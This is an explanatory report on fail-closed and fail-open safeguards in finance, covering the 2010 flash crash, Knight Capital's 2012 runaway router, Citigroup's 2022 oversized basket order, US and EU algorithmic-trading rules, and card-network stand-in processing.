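Failing closed can harm a market, although it looks much easier in finance than in aviation because a trading program can stop sending orders in a fraction of a second without endangering an aircraft. On 6 May 2010, many automated traders in the US paused at about the same time, each to protect its own firm, and some shares briefly sold for one cent because so few buyers were left. Not stopping can also do harm. On 1 August 2012, the broker Knight Capital took 45 minutes to stop a single malfunctioning program and lost more than $460 million.

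### A sale with no price limit

Staff of the two US market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), jointly investigated the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. According to their report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), the trouble began in E-mini futures, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. Markets had already been falling that day when, at 2:32 pm New York time, a mutual fund group started a program to sell 75,000 of these contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect against a fall in the shares it owned.

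The program aimed to sell contracts equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. This makes sense if high volume means that many investors want to buy. But on 6 May, much of the volume came from high-frequency traders, firms whose computers typically hold a position only briefly. They bought from the fund at first, then sold the contracts on, often to each other. In one 14-second period, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold.

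All this trading made the fund's program sell faster. Suppose 100,000 contracts change hands in one minute, so the program sells 9,000 in the next. If traders then pass contracts back and forth until the volume reaches 200,000, the program sells 18,000, even though no new buyers have appeared. The fund completed its entire sale in about 20 minutes, whereas an earlier sale of similar size had taken more than five hours.

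The program's share of the blame for the crash is disputed. It sold more than half its contracts after the price had begun to recover, so the size of the sale alone can't explain the fall. In 2015 US authorities charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, who had placed large sell orders that day intending to cancel them. He pleaded guilty the following year.

By 2:45 pm, standing offers to buy E-minis were worth about $58 million, less than 1% of that morning's level. Sales of just 1,100 contracts then pushed the price down more than 1% in about half a second.

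### Each firm stops for itself

A second shortage of buyers followed in individual shares. Many firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell had set their systems to pause after a large price move. The CFTC and SEC report that staff at these firms then had to work out whether the prices were real or a data error, how close the firm was to its risk limits, and whether exchanges might later cancel the trades.

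Trading firms were seriously worried that exchanges would cancel some of their trades. If a firm bought a share at $10 and sold it at $12, and the exchange then cancelled only the purchase, the firm would owe a share that might cost $30 to replace. Some firms resumed trading with a wider gap between their buying and selling prices, some traded less, and a significant number withdrew completely.

Each pause was a sensible fail-closed default for the firm that made it. A firm whose software had never been run on such prices would have taken a risk by continuing to trade. But many firms had similar triggers, and the same fall in prices set them off together. Suppose ten firms each offer to buy 1,000 shares in a company at about $40. If one pauses, a seller can still find buyers for 9,000 shares. If all ten pause, the seller's order goes to whatever offers are left.

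The extreme prices in the 2010 flash crash were often stub quotes, which firms posted at levels such as one cent only to satisfy a formal duty to quote. Between 2:40 and 3:00 pm, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level, and exchanges later cancelled them. However, more than 98% of the shares traded in those 20 minutes changed hands within 10% of their 2:40 price.

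The trading firms' pauses had a common cause, as when one calibration mistake makes all of a reactor's channels miss an emergency. But each firm's safeguard worked as intended. A reactor's operator also owns all the channels and can test them together, whereas no trading firm could know how many of its rivals would stop at the same price.

Mass withdrawal explains the one-cent trades better than it explains the first plunge in futures. High-frequency traders in the E-mini behaved on 6 May much as they had on the three previous days. They added to the fall by quickly selling what they had just bought. A rule that forbade firms to pause would therefore not have prevented all of the crash, and it might have bankrupted some firms.

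### Five seconds without trading

The futures exchange, CME, had a safeguard called Stop Logic, which pauses trading if a chain of stop orders would move the price too far. A stop order is an instruction to sell if the price falls to a certain level, and one such sale can push the price down far enough to trigger the next. At 2:45:28 pm, Stop Logic paused E-mini trading for five seconds, during which traders could still enter, change or cancel orders.

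When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise. The CFTC and SEC found that selling pressure had partly eased during the pause and that more buyers had entered the market. CME Group (2010) went further and credited the pause with "ultimately leading to the market rally". CME has an obvious interest in that conclusion, and we can't tell from a single episode whether buyers would have arrived in those five seconds anyway.

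Still, there is good reason to think the pause helped. A firm that pauses alone loses business to its rivals and can't know what they will do next. When the exchange stops everyone, no firm loses trades by taking time to think, and buy orders can build up before the next trade.

But the pause covered only futures, and the shortage of buyers for shares continued. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture traded at one cent about two minutes after the E-mini reopened. The New York Stock Exchange also slowed trading in stocks that moved sharply, but other exchanges kept trading the same stocks, so orders could go there instead.

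CME has since tried to coordinate related markets more closely. CQG's *Introduction to the CME Globex Velocity Logic*, a page from a trading-software vendor, describes another brief pause in futures that also stops trading in the options based on them. The options stay paused until a few seconds after the futures resume, so traders have a reliable futures price before they have to value the options.

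### Today's halts

The US already had market-wide halts in 2010, but the first one required a 10% fall in the Dow Jones index, and prices began to recover just before the fall reached that level. The exchanges later lowered the thresholds and added halts for single stocks.

| Halt | Trigger | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Market-wide, level 1 | S&P 500 falls 7% from the previous close before 3:25 pm | 15-minute halt |
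| Market-wide, level 2 | S&P 500 falls 13% before 3:25 pm | Another 15-minute halt |
| Market-wide, level 3 | S&P 500 falls 20% at any time in the regular session | Trading ends for the day |
| Single stock | Price stuck at the edge of its permitted band for 15 seconds | Pause of at least five minutes |

The band for a large company's shares is usually 5% either side of their average price over the previous five minutes. If that average is $40, exchanges won't execute a trade below $38 or above $42. If sellers are offering shares at $38 and nobody buys them within 15 seconds, the stock's main exchange pauses trading. The band prevents one-cent trades like those in 2010, even if every market maker has left the market. Regulators also banned stub quotes.

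Halts can do harm too. On 24 August 2015, exchanges halted trading in 471 individual securities a total of 1,278 times. Many of these securities were exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of shares. Traders normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its basket by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. They can't do this if the fund is halted, and they can't value the basket properly if many of the shares in it are halted. Some funds fell much further than the shares they owned. Like the firms' pauses in 2010, the halts were uncoordinated, although this time the exchanges were applying a common rule.

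The market-wide halts had their first big test in March 2020, when fears about Covid-19 triggered level 1 on four days. Trading resumed each time, and the index never fell far enough to reach the 13% threshold, although it closed down 12% on 16 March. A working group that included the exchanges concluded in 2021 that the halts had calmed trading without causing harm. Exchanges designed the halts, so the finding is less persuasive than one by outsiders.

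### Do traders rush to sell before a halt?

One objection to halts is that they encourage the panic they are meant to stop. If the index has fallen 6% and an investor needs cash today, waiting to sell is risky, because a further 1% fall would halt trading. If enough investors sell for this reason, they cause the halt. Economists call this the magnet effect, and Avanidhar Subrahmanyam set out the theory in 1994.

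The best-known example comes from China, which introduced market-wide halts in January 2016. A 5% fall stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall ended it for the day. On 7 January, the index's loss reached 7% only about two minutes after trading resumed from the 15-minute halt. The regulator suspended the scheme that evening, in its first week.

China's design probably made the effect much worse. After a 5% fall, sellers knew that a further drop of two percentage points would prevent them from selling until the next day. The first two US thresholds are six points apart, and reaching the second halts trading for only another 15 minutes. But bad news might have driven prices down just as quickly without the halts.

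The US record is a weak test of the magnet effect. On three of the four days in March 2020, prices had already fallen overnight and the halt came within six minutes of the opening, so traders had hardly any time to see the threshold approaching and rush to trade before it was reached. A slow decline towards 7% in the middle of the day would be a much better test, but only one of the four halts came after the morning.

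### Knight Capital's eighth server

Knight, which handled about 10% of trading in US-listed shares, lost money when its automated system malfunctioned and kept trading. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how a partial software update caused the loss. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings.

Knight's automated router, SMARS, split a customer's order (the "parent") into smaller "child" orders for different exchanges. The router still contained code for Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares it had traded and stopped once it had filled the parent order. In 2005 Knight moved that counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

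In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange scheme for small investors. It was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on, a yes-or-no marker on each order. From 27 July, Knight installed the new code in stages on its eight servers. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked the installation.

The scheme opened on 1 August. From about 8:01 am, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Unlike the Air France crew, the staff had messages that pointed towards the fault, and almost an hour and a half to act before the market opened at 9:30. But Knight hadn't designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

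After the market opened, seven servers worked correctly. On the eighth, the reused flag activated Power Peg, which had no counter to stop it. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders had been filled but did not send this information to the router. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or nearly 19,000 per order.

Knight's engineers tried to find the fault while the router was still trading. In one attempt they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, so the flag started Power Peg on those as well. The previous version was the problem, although going back to it is usually a sensible response to a bad update. Disconnecting the router would have stopped the orders even if no one understood the fault.

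After Knight stopped the router, it still held about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy, and it had to buy back about $3.15 billion of shares it had sold without owning. It lost more than $460 million on these positions, or over $10 million for every minute the router ran. Stopping orders therefore makes a trading firm safe only if it can afford to hold its existing positions. Knight needed outside investors to rescue it within days, and its parent company combined with the trading firm GETCO in July 2013.

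Knight's trading also affected other traders. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half the trading and the price moved by over 10%. Single-stock halts at the time required a 10% move within five minutes, so a slower price distortion could fail to trigger one. Because exchange halts depend on price moves, a firm can also ruin itself across many stocks at once without moving any one price enough to cause a halt.

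### The checks that existed and the checks that didn't

Knight had quite a few controls. The SEC found that some were in the wrong place and others could show a problem but not stop an order.

| Check | Did Knight have it? | Why the orders continued |
|---|---|---|
| Error checks before orders reached the router | Yes | The error arose inside the router |
| Cap on how far an order's price could be from the market | Yes | It didn't cover these orders, which arrived before the opening |
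| $2 million limit on the account where unmatched trades collected | Yes | Exceeding it didn't block orders |
| Screen showing the firm's positions | Yes | It had no automatic alerts and relied on people watching |
| Comparison of orders leaving the router with orders entering it | No | Nothing flagged the millions of extra child orders |
| Firm-wide capital limit that blocked new orders | No | The router could keep spending |
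| Second person to check new code | No | Nobody noticed the missed server |
| Procedure for halting a faulty router | No | Staff tried to repair it during live trading |

Senior staff noticed a large position building up soon after the market opened. But the account mixed trades from several sources, so they couldn't quickly tell where the position came from. The screen also didn't show the limits, and it lagged when trading was heavy, so its figures were wrong that morning.

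The $2 million limit could have ended the incident almost immediately if Knight had connected it to the router. Knight's unwanted positions reached more than 3,000 times that amount. The firm knew how to build such a connection, because one of its trading groups had strategies that shut down automatically when they breached their profit-and-loss limits.

Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data to generate live prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system without asking whether others could also send erroneous orders.

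### What Rule 15c3-5 requires

When the router failed, Knight had been subject for a year to a rule meant to prevent this kind of loss. The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, in November 2010, and most of it applied from July 2011. It covers brokers that can trade directly on a stock exchange or a similar electronic market. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010), which announced the rule, gives the example of a faulty algorithm sending 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If unnoticed for two minutes, it would send 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

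Before the rule, some brokers let customers send orders to exchanges under the broker's name without any checks, a practice known as naked access. The rule ended this and requires brokers to have controls "reasonably designed" to reject orders that would exceed a preset credit limit for a customer or a capital limit for the firm. The controls must also catch orders that look like mistakes because of their price or size, or that seem to be duplicates.

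These checks must happen before an order reaches the market. The SEC staff's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) rejects "chase and cancel", in which a broker lets a bad order through and immediately tries to withdraw it, because the order might trade first. The answers are not themselves binding, but they follow the wording of the rule closely.

A customer or trading program cannot exceed a limit set under the rule, but the broker can raise the limit. The staff say the broker may do this after the limit has blocked orders, if the circumstances justify it and the broker records why. This helps when a financially sound customer has an unusually busy day, but it also means the protection can depend on one person's judgement while an impatient customer waits.

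The broker must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify annually that they comply. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the US brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, treats periodic testing of the controls as the basis for that certificate. In March 2012, Knight's chief executive certified only that the firm had "processes" to comply. The SEC called this a violation but accepted that the error in wording was unintentional. Knight had never considered in its reviews that the router might malfunction, so a correctly worded certificate wouldn't have stopped it.

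Knight paid $12 million to settle the first case brought under the rule (SEC, 2013). Its trading loss was much larger and probably did more to persuade other brokers to improve their controls.

The rule doesn't apply to futures, where the flash crash began. The CFTC proposed detailed rules for automated futures trading in 2015 but withdrew them in 2020 and adopted broader principles that make futures exchanges responsible for managing the risks.

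### If the control itself fails

*Risk management controls for brokers or dealers with market access* (2011), in the Code of Federal Regulations, does not specify whether orders must stop while a broker's limit checker is down. It requires a system for reviewing the controls and "promptly addressing any issues". None of the 19 questions in the SEC staff's guidance covers a failed control either.

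The rule is still most naturally read as requiring brokers to fail closed. A broker has to prevent excessive orders from entering the market, and it can't do that if it forwards unchecked orders. A system built to bypass a broken checker would be very hard to defend as "reasonably designed" to prevent them. But the same phrase means that a reasonably designed control can fail without the broker having broken the rule. A crashed checker is also the easy case, because the broker can detect the crash. Knight's position screen kept running with inaccurate figures, and a limit checker that relied on such figures could approve orders it should block.

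The Knight order comes closest to requiring a kill function. The SEC faulted the firm for having no procedures to halt the router in response to its own abnormal activity, and wrote that technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. The SEC based this on the general duty to manage risk, since the rule doesn't mention disconnection. The order is a settlement, so no court tested that reading. European rules do name a kill function.

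In most later cases, people had weakened the controls. In 2014 Morgan Stanley paid $4 million after its staff raised a customer's limit from $200 million to $750 million in one day without enough inquiry, which let through a rogue trader's orders. Goldman Sachs paid $7 million in 2015 after a software error generated about 16,000 mispriced options orders and an employee lifted automatic blocks on some of them. In 2016 Merrill Lynch paid $12.5 million, partly because its limits were too high to be effective. For one stock that traded about 79,000 shares a day, it allowed orders of up to 5 million shares. A limit that high avoids stopping valid orders, but it will almost certainly fail to stop erroneous ones.

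Blocking every order after a fault can also be costly. A firm that has just bought $3.5 billion of shares by mistake may need to sell some, which a complete block would prevent. A better design might stop the faulty program but keep a separate, simple route, with its own limit checks, for orders that reduce the firm's exposure. The rule permits this if those orders are also checked before they reach the market.

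The rule's core requirements had not changed by 2025. In 2023 the SEC proposed extending Regulation SCI, its rules on the resilience of exchanges' computers, to the largest brokers, which would have had to maintain and test backup systems and report serious failures. The proposal would have dealt with broken systems more directly than the existing rule does, but the SEC withdrew it in June 2025.

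Trading hours are also getting longer. In February 2025 the SEC approved a plan by the exchange NYSE Arca to trade for 22 hours each weekday. The single-stock price bands then covered only the regular session, from 9:30 am to 4 pm, whereas Rule 15c3-5 applies at all hours. At night, when there are fewer buyers to absorb a mistaken order, markets may therefore have to rely more on brokers' own controls.

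## Citigroup's 2022 trading error and the European rules on algorithms

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London broker meant to sell $58 million of European shares but created orders for $444 billion. Unlike Knight Capital's router, which had nothing to stop its unwanted orders, Citigroup's systems automatically blocked or suspended most of the trader's orders, but the firm still sold $1.4 billion of shares in 14 minutes. European rules already required trading firms to have automatic blocks, live monitoring and a kill function, and all three played a part that morning.

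### How $58 million became $444 billion

In the UK, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversees the broker's conduct in markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) oversees its financial soundness. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader was responding to a client's request to sell futures on a global share index. The deal would expose Citigroup to a fall in those shares, so the trader began selling European shares as a hedge, a position that gains when the other one loses.

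One of the tools for building such a basket of shares was unavailable, so the trader entered the order directly into the order management system. The system had one field for the basket's value in dollars and another for the number of index units, and the trader typed the intended dollar value, 58 million, into the units field. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the resulting basket, which contained orders for 349 stocks in 13 countries, was more than 7,000 times too large.

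The trader checked the total, but in a field that relied on an outside price feed, which was down. The software used −1 as the missing price and displayed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected to see. An error message would have been much safer than this plausible wrong number. Other fields on the screen showed the correct total.

At 8:56 am, a single pop-up listed 711 warnings, only 18 of them visible without scrolling. According to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024), 65 came from hard blocks and the rest from soft blocks. The trader could cancel the whole basket or override all the soft warnings with one click, and overrode them without reading the full list. A final box gave the value of the remaining orders as about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

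### What stopped the orders

| Control | How it worked | Orders stopped | Value stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size limits in the order system | Hard block | 58 | $248 billion |
| Other warnings in the pop-up | Soft block | None | None |
| Final box with the total | Trader had to click "OK" | None | None |
| Checks on entry to the algorithmic trading system | Automatic rejection | 7 | $7 billion |
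| Limits applied during trading | Automatic suspension | 242 | $163 billion |
| Two monitoring teams | Staff had to act on alerts | None | None |

Automatic controls stopped about 94% of the basket by value, although the suspended orders had already sold some shares. Most suspensions came from a limit on how fast the system could send orders. That limit wasn't designed to catch an error in basket size.

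The algorithm also slowed the damage because it was designed to spread its sales over the rest of the day in line with normal trading volume. It had sold only a small part of each order when the trader cancelled the basket at 9:10. If it had sent the whole basket to the exchanges at once, there would have been almost no time to intervene.

An index of European shares outside the UK fell just over 4% below its previous close within five minutes. The FCA says only that the fall coincided with the sales, which were about 24 times what the trader had intended. Citigroup lost $48 million. The FCA fined it £27.8 million and the PRA £33.9 million, each after a 30% discount for settling. 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a barrister who advised the PRA, calls the case the PRA's first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules.

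### Why the hard blocks let so much through

One of the hard blocks capped the order for each stock at $2 billion. The intended basket averaged about $166,000 per stock, so an order could be roughly 12,000 times too large and still pass. In principle, 349 orders just below the limit could have added up to almost $700 billion.

A hard block on the total value of the basket would have cancelled every order. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, set at $4 billion by 2022. The firm extended it to the London desk only 11 days after the error, when it also cut the limit for each stock to $250 million.

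A $4 billion limit would still miss many mistakes. If the trader had entered a basket worth $3.9 billion, 67 times the intended size, it would have passed. A lower limit would catch more errors but also block some large, legitimate trades. Firms therefore often set a soft block below the hard one, so that unusual trades get a second look but can still go through.

Citigroup had a soft block like this for baskets over $100 million. It was triggered, but the software could not calculate the basket's value, or "wave notional", because the price feed was missing. The warning, "Due to lack of market data, Wave notional cannot be found", was at the bottom of the list, and the trader dismissed it with the same click as the others. The block therefore failed open when its data were missing. The algorithmic trading system rejected seven orders because of missing data and markets closed for the holiday,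 so the firm's systems treated missing data in opposite ways at two stages of the same trade.

Another automatic control suspended trading in a stock if its price moved too far after the order arrived. Citigroup had raised the threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices volatile, and had not reviewed it since. On the day of the error, this control suspended only eight orders. Loosening the control during a crisis was reasonable, but the bank should have set a date to review the change.

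Soft blocks work only if people take them seriously, and people learn to dismiss warnings that appear often and rarely matter. After a smaller error in November 2020, a Citigroup trader said the pop-up often appeared because of problems with price data and limits. In August 2020, the firm's internal auditors had found that nobody checked whether traders' overrides were appropriate.

### Why the monitoring teams missed it

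The team that normally watched orders from Citigroup's own desks was on leave. At 8:48, eight minutes before the error, it handed over to a team that usually watched clients' orders. The second team then received 284 alerts in six seconds, each about an order worth more than $25 million, and did not escalate them. As the market fell, the second team called other desks and searched news services to find out why.

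Another team was supposed to watch independently for signs of disorderly trading, but its software filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. The monitoring team emailed the covering team 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the basket, then followed up four hours later.

The trader found the error at 9:07 while checking whether a colleague had recorded the client's trade correctly. The risk screen should have shown that Citigroup would gain from a rise in share prices, with an exposure of about $1.1 billion. Instead, it showed an $800 million exposure in the opposite direction, growing quickly. The trader needed several attempts and another three and a half minutes to cancel the orders.

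An earlier incident shows how monitoring can fail together with the control it depends on. In January 2021, Citigroup switched off a redundant check in its order router, and a software bug disabled several other checks, including one for duplicate orders. That May, the router generated more than a million orders for a single stock, at about 600 a second. Citigroup's monitoring staff received no alert because the alerts came from the disabled check, and an exchange noticed the problem instead.

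### What European firms must test

The main European rules on these controls are in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), known as RTS 6. It legally binds investment firms that use algorithms to trade. Unlike the US market access rule, it also covers how firms develop and test the algorithms.

Under Article 5, firms need a testing method that ensures an algorithm does not behave in unintended ways, keeps working in stressed markets and can be switched off if necessary. A person chosen by senior management must authorise each new algorithm or substantial update. Article 6 requires tests of how the firm's system communicates with the exchange, and Article 7 requires most other testing to take place away from the live system. Article 8 requires the firm to limit an algorithm's orders, positions and number of markets before it starts trading.

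Article 9 requires firms to carry out a self-assessment every year, which includes testing whether their systems and controls can handle twice the highest volume of messages and trades from the previous six months. These tests are useful for checking capacity, but they wouldn't reveal a badly chosen limit or an order typed into the wrong field.

The PRA found that Citigroup tested its systems one at a time and never tested how an order moved through several of them. Testing an oversized basket from entry to exchange could have revealed that London had no limit on a basket's total size.

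### Hard blocks and overrides under RTS 6

Article 15 requires firms to cap the number of messages they send and to block orders automatically if their price, value or volume is outside set limits. Firms must also limit how many times an algorithm can repeat a strategy. Once it reaches that limit, the system must disable the algorithm until a designated person turns it back on. Such a limit could have stopped Knight's router early on.

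If a firm wants to send a blocked order anyway, its risk managers must verify the override and a designated person must authorise it. The firm may do this only temporarily, for a specific trade and in exceptional circumstances.

The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates national regulators in the EU, explained how it interprets these requirements in its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (February 2026). The briefing followed a joint review of firms' controls, prompted by the 2022 crash in Nordic share prices. ESMA considers hard blocks mandatory and strongly recommends soft blocks. A block doesn't count as hard if a trader or trading desk can override it, and traders may not split an order into smaller pieces to get around a hard block.

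ESMA also recommends requiring traders to do something deliberate to pass a soft block, such as re-entering the order's details. At Citigroup, this would have given the trader a second chance to notice the wrong field. When several soft blocks trigger together, monitoring staff should get an alert.

If an algorithm divides a large order into smaller ones, ESMA expects the firm to check the original order, each smaller order and their running total. The check on the running total is meant to catch a program stuck in a loop, as Knight's was. The briefing isn't binding, but national regulators are likely to use it when they inspect firms.

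Article 15 doesn't specifically require a limit on the total value of a basket. The UK regulators based their cases on broader duties, including one to have "appropriate trading thresholds and limits". A firm could therefore have every control named in Article 15 and still break the rules if it leaves an obvious gap.

Like the US rule, Article 15 does not specify what happens when a check can't run, and the most natural reading is again that the blocks must fail closed. This reading is stronger in Europe because firms must carry out the checks on all orders, whereas the US rule requires only "reasonably designed" controls.

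### Why a kill function is not a fail-closed default

Article 12 requires a firm to be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately, on every exchange it uses. The firm must also know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order, so that it can stop a faulty algorithm without stopping everything else.

But someone or something has to trigger the cancellation. If nobody notices the fault, the orders continue, so a system whose only protection is a kill function fails open. At Citigroup, more than ten minutes passed before anyone realised that orders needed cancelling. Some exchanges offer a service that comes closer to failing closed. It cancels a firm's open orders automatically if the firm's connection drops, even if nobody has noticed a fault, but it doesn't stop a faulty program that stays connected.

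To shorten the delay, Article 16 requires both the trader in charge of an algorithm and an independent risk team to monitor it live, using systems that generate alerts within five seconds of an event. The firm must also have a process for acting on alerts as soon as possible, but the article sets no deadline for a human response. Citigroup's systems produced hundreds of alerts within seconds, and the delay came from the people and software meant to handle them.

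Cancelling orders can also leave a firm exposed. Suppose a firm buys $100 million of futures from a client and starts selling $100 million of shares as a hedge. If it uses the kill function after selling $40 million of shares, $60 million of the futures is unhedged, and a 3% fall in prices would cost it $1.8 million. Completed trades stay on the firm's books, as they did at Knight.

The European Commission addressed part of this problem in Article 14, on business continuity. Firms need a policy for using the kill function and another way to manage their open orders and positions after a shutdown. They must plan for events such as the loss of data, staff or outside suppliers, and be able to shut down an algorithm without creating disorderly trading. A controlled shutdown of this kind is harder to design than a button that cancels everything. Firms must review and test these arrangements every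 year.

### What exchanges must do

Exchanges have corresponding duties under MiFID II, the EU's main law on financial markets. They must reject orders that exceed preset price and volume limits or are clearly mistaken, and be able to halt trading after a large price move. They must also give their members a way to test algorithms. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2016), known as RTS 7, sets more detailed rules and requires exchanges to assess their own compliance.

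Exchanges must have a kill function too. If a technical fault prevents a trading firm from cancelling its orders, the firm can ask the exchange to cancel them. This backs up the firm's own kill function, but only if someone at the firm knows there is a problem.

Exchange limits can't replace a firm's own, because each exchange sees only the orders sent to it. Citigroup's basket was divided among exchanges in 13 countries, and the algorithm broke each order into small pieces, so only Citigroup could see that they were all part of a single $444 billion mistake.

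### Who checks an algorithm, and when

Under RTS 6, a firm tests its own trading algorithms, and someone chosen by its management approves them. The firm's risk managers write the annual self-assessment, its internal auditors (if it has any) review it, and senior management approves it. No authority certifies the algorithms before use, whereas aviation regulators must approve an airliner's design before the aircraft carries passengers.

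Regulators license trading firms, and firms must notify them of algorithmic trading. Regulators can inspect a firm, ask for information and punish breaches. ESMA expects national regulators to verify that the right people in each firm carried out and approved the annual self-assessment. The regulator still mostly checks the firm's process and records, and may never run the algorithm.

The PRA's dealings with Citigroup show the limits of this approach. The PRA criticised the firm's controls every year from 2018 to 2021. In August 2020 it wrote to firms, including Citigroup, about the importance of automatic blocks on large trades. In November 2021 it told Citigroup to commission an outside review of its systems for high-frequency trading. Citigroup fixed many of the problems, but in May 2022 its London desk still had no limit on the total value of a basket.

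Certification might have caught the missing limit, but firms change trading algorithms far more often than manufacturers change airliners. Having a regulator approve every update would be slow and could delay urgent repairs. It might be more practical for regulators to send test orders, including some that are far too large, through a firm's complete system to see whether its blocks work.

### AI in trading

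Neither MiFID II nor RTS 6 mentions AI specifically, but both apply to algorithms that use it. In 2026 ESMA advised national regulators to examine how firms account for AI in their annual self-assessments. Firms must be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions, and their compliance staff need at least a general understanding of it.

Retraining makes it difficult to decide when an algorithm needs new tests. RTS 6 requires testing before a substantial update, and ESMA lists retraining a machine-learning component among the changes after which firms should consider testing again. ESMA also warns that small adjustments can add up to a major change that nobody has tested. Suppose a model retrains every night and its typical order grows by 1% each time. Each change is small, but after 70 nights the typical order has about doubled. A firm could detect this by comparing the current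 model with the last version it fully tested, as well as with the previous night's.

EASA's 2025 proposal for aircraft avoids the problem by banning safety-related AI from learning in service. ESMA's briefing has no such ban, which makes hard blocks more important. Like run-time assurance, they apply a simple check, in this case to the size of each order. But this check can't identify a normal-sized order that is a bad idea, or predict whether other firms' models are about to sell for the same reason.

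The EU's AI Act currently adds few requirements for trading algorithms. According to ESMA, they fall outside the Act's high-risk category, which has the strictest requirements, although the EU reviews the list of high-risk uses every year. A trading system that interacts directly with people may have to meet the Act's transparency rules.

The UK kept RTS 6 as domestic law after leaving the EU. The FCA and PRA can now amend it separately, and the FCA's version has additional articles on definitions and scope. The FCA's 2024 notice on Citigroup still listed the main European requirements, including live monitoring, pre-trade controls, annual self-assessment and a kill function. ESMA's briefing doesn't apply in the UK, and the UK has no equivalent of the AI Act. In 2025 the FCA's stated policy was to rely on its existing rules for AI rather than write new ones, so a UK firm that uses AI to trade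 has the same duties that Citigroup breached with conventional software.

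## AI in lending and payments: the EU AI Act and financial supervisors

Blocking a doubtful share order mostly affects the firm that sent it, but blocking a card payment can leave a customer unable to buy petrol or food. Card networks therefore approve some purchases when they can't reach the customer's bank, which is a limited form of failing open. Lenders have no such arrangement. The EU's AI Act will require that people be able to stop an AI system that scores borrowers, but it lets lenders decide what happens to applicants while the system is off.

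### When the bank doesn't answer

When a customer taps a card, a network such as Visa or Mastercard passes the request to the issuer, the bank that provided the card. The issuer checks the account and looks for signs of fraud. If it doesn't reply in time, the network can answer for it, which the industry calls stand-in processing. Every issuer on Visa's network has this backup, according to Nilson Report's *Visa Adds Artificial Intelligence to Stand-In Processing*, and issuers set their own parameters for it.

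Suppose an issuer lets the network approve purchases of up to $100 each and $300 a day (invented limits). During an outage, a customer can still buy $40 of groceries but not a $900 television. A thief with a stolen card can take at most $300 that day.

Stand-in processing skips only some of the usual checks. Under Mastercard's *Transaction Processing Rules* (2025), the network must still verify the code that a chip generates for each purchase, which shows that the card is genuine. But the network may not know whether the customer still has enough money in the account.

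The same rules set the opposite default for a broken chip. If a terminal can't read the chip and falls back on the magnetic stripe, issuers in Canada, Europe, Latin America, the Middle East and Africa must refuse the purchase when the shop is also in one of those regions. The defaults probably differ because a criminal can easily cause this fault by copying a stolen stripe onto a card with a dead chip, while taking a bank offline is much harder.

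### Who bears the loss

The issuer is liable for every purchase that Mastercard approves in stand-in. This gives issuers a reason to set very low limits, while shops and the network benefit from approvals. Mastercard therefore requires issuers to use stand-in, with some regional variations, and doesn't let them set limits below its defaults. An issuer can block stand-in for unused card numbers or where regulation forbids it, but it generally can't choose to fail closed.

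Mastercard also penalises unreliable issuers. If an issuer's outages, malfunctions and timeouts cause more than 2% of its cash-machine and Maestro debit transactions to fail for two months running, it may have to pay $15,000, rising to $20,000 for a third occurrence. Even when their systems are working, issuers of Mastercard credit cards must approve at least 70% of cash-machine requests. These are contractual duties rather than laws, but an issuer must follow them to stay on the network.

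An outage can also start outside the issuer. In October 2025, a change at Visa stopped its North American traffic from reaching Marqeta, which processes card payments for other companies. Marqeta's *STIPs on the Visa Network* (2025) describes intermittent declines and more stand-in decisions until Visa reversed the change. Marqeta's customers then began to receive reports of the transactions they had missed. Payment records do preserve the cause, since the codes in Fiserv's *Stand-in Details* distinguish a Visa request that timed out from one where the issuer was unavailable.

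Stand-in processing can't help if the network itself fails. During roughly ten hours on 1 June 2018, about 5.2 million of 51.2 million Visa transactions in Europe failed. Visa told a UK parliamentary committee that a switch in one data centre had partly failed, and that this kept the backup switch from taking over. A complete failure would probably have done less harm, because the backup would have detected it.

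### How many good purchases stand-in refuses

Fixed limits are crude, and issuers tend to set them cautiously. Visa's *Smarter STIP*, the company's account of its newer system, reports that 67% of transactions are approved in stand-in and 93% when issuers decide themselves. It also reports 101 million transactions a year during outages. If those transactions resembled ordinary ones, stand-in was refusing about 26 million purchases a year that issuers would have approved.

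Individual outages can be much worse than the average. In February 2019, a Canadian processor was down for eight hours, and stand-in processing declined all 600,000 transactions. At the normal approval rate, about 558,000 would have been approved.

In October 2020, Visa introduced a neural network that predicts whether each issuer would have approved a transaction. Visa trained it on six months of transactions, treating each account's history as a sequence, much as a language model treats words in a sentence. Most refusals have causes other than fraud, such as a low balance or a spending limit, so the network isn't a fraud detector.

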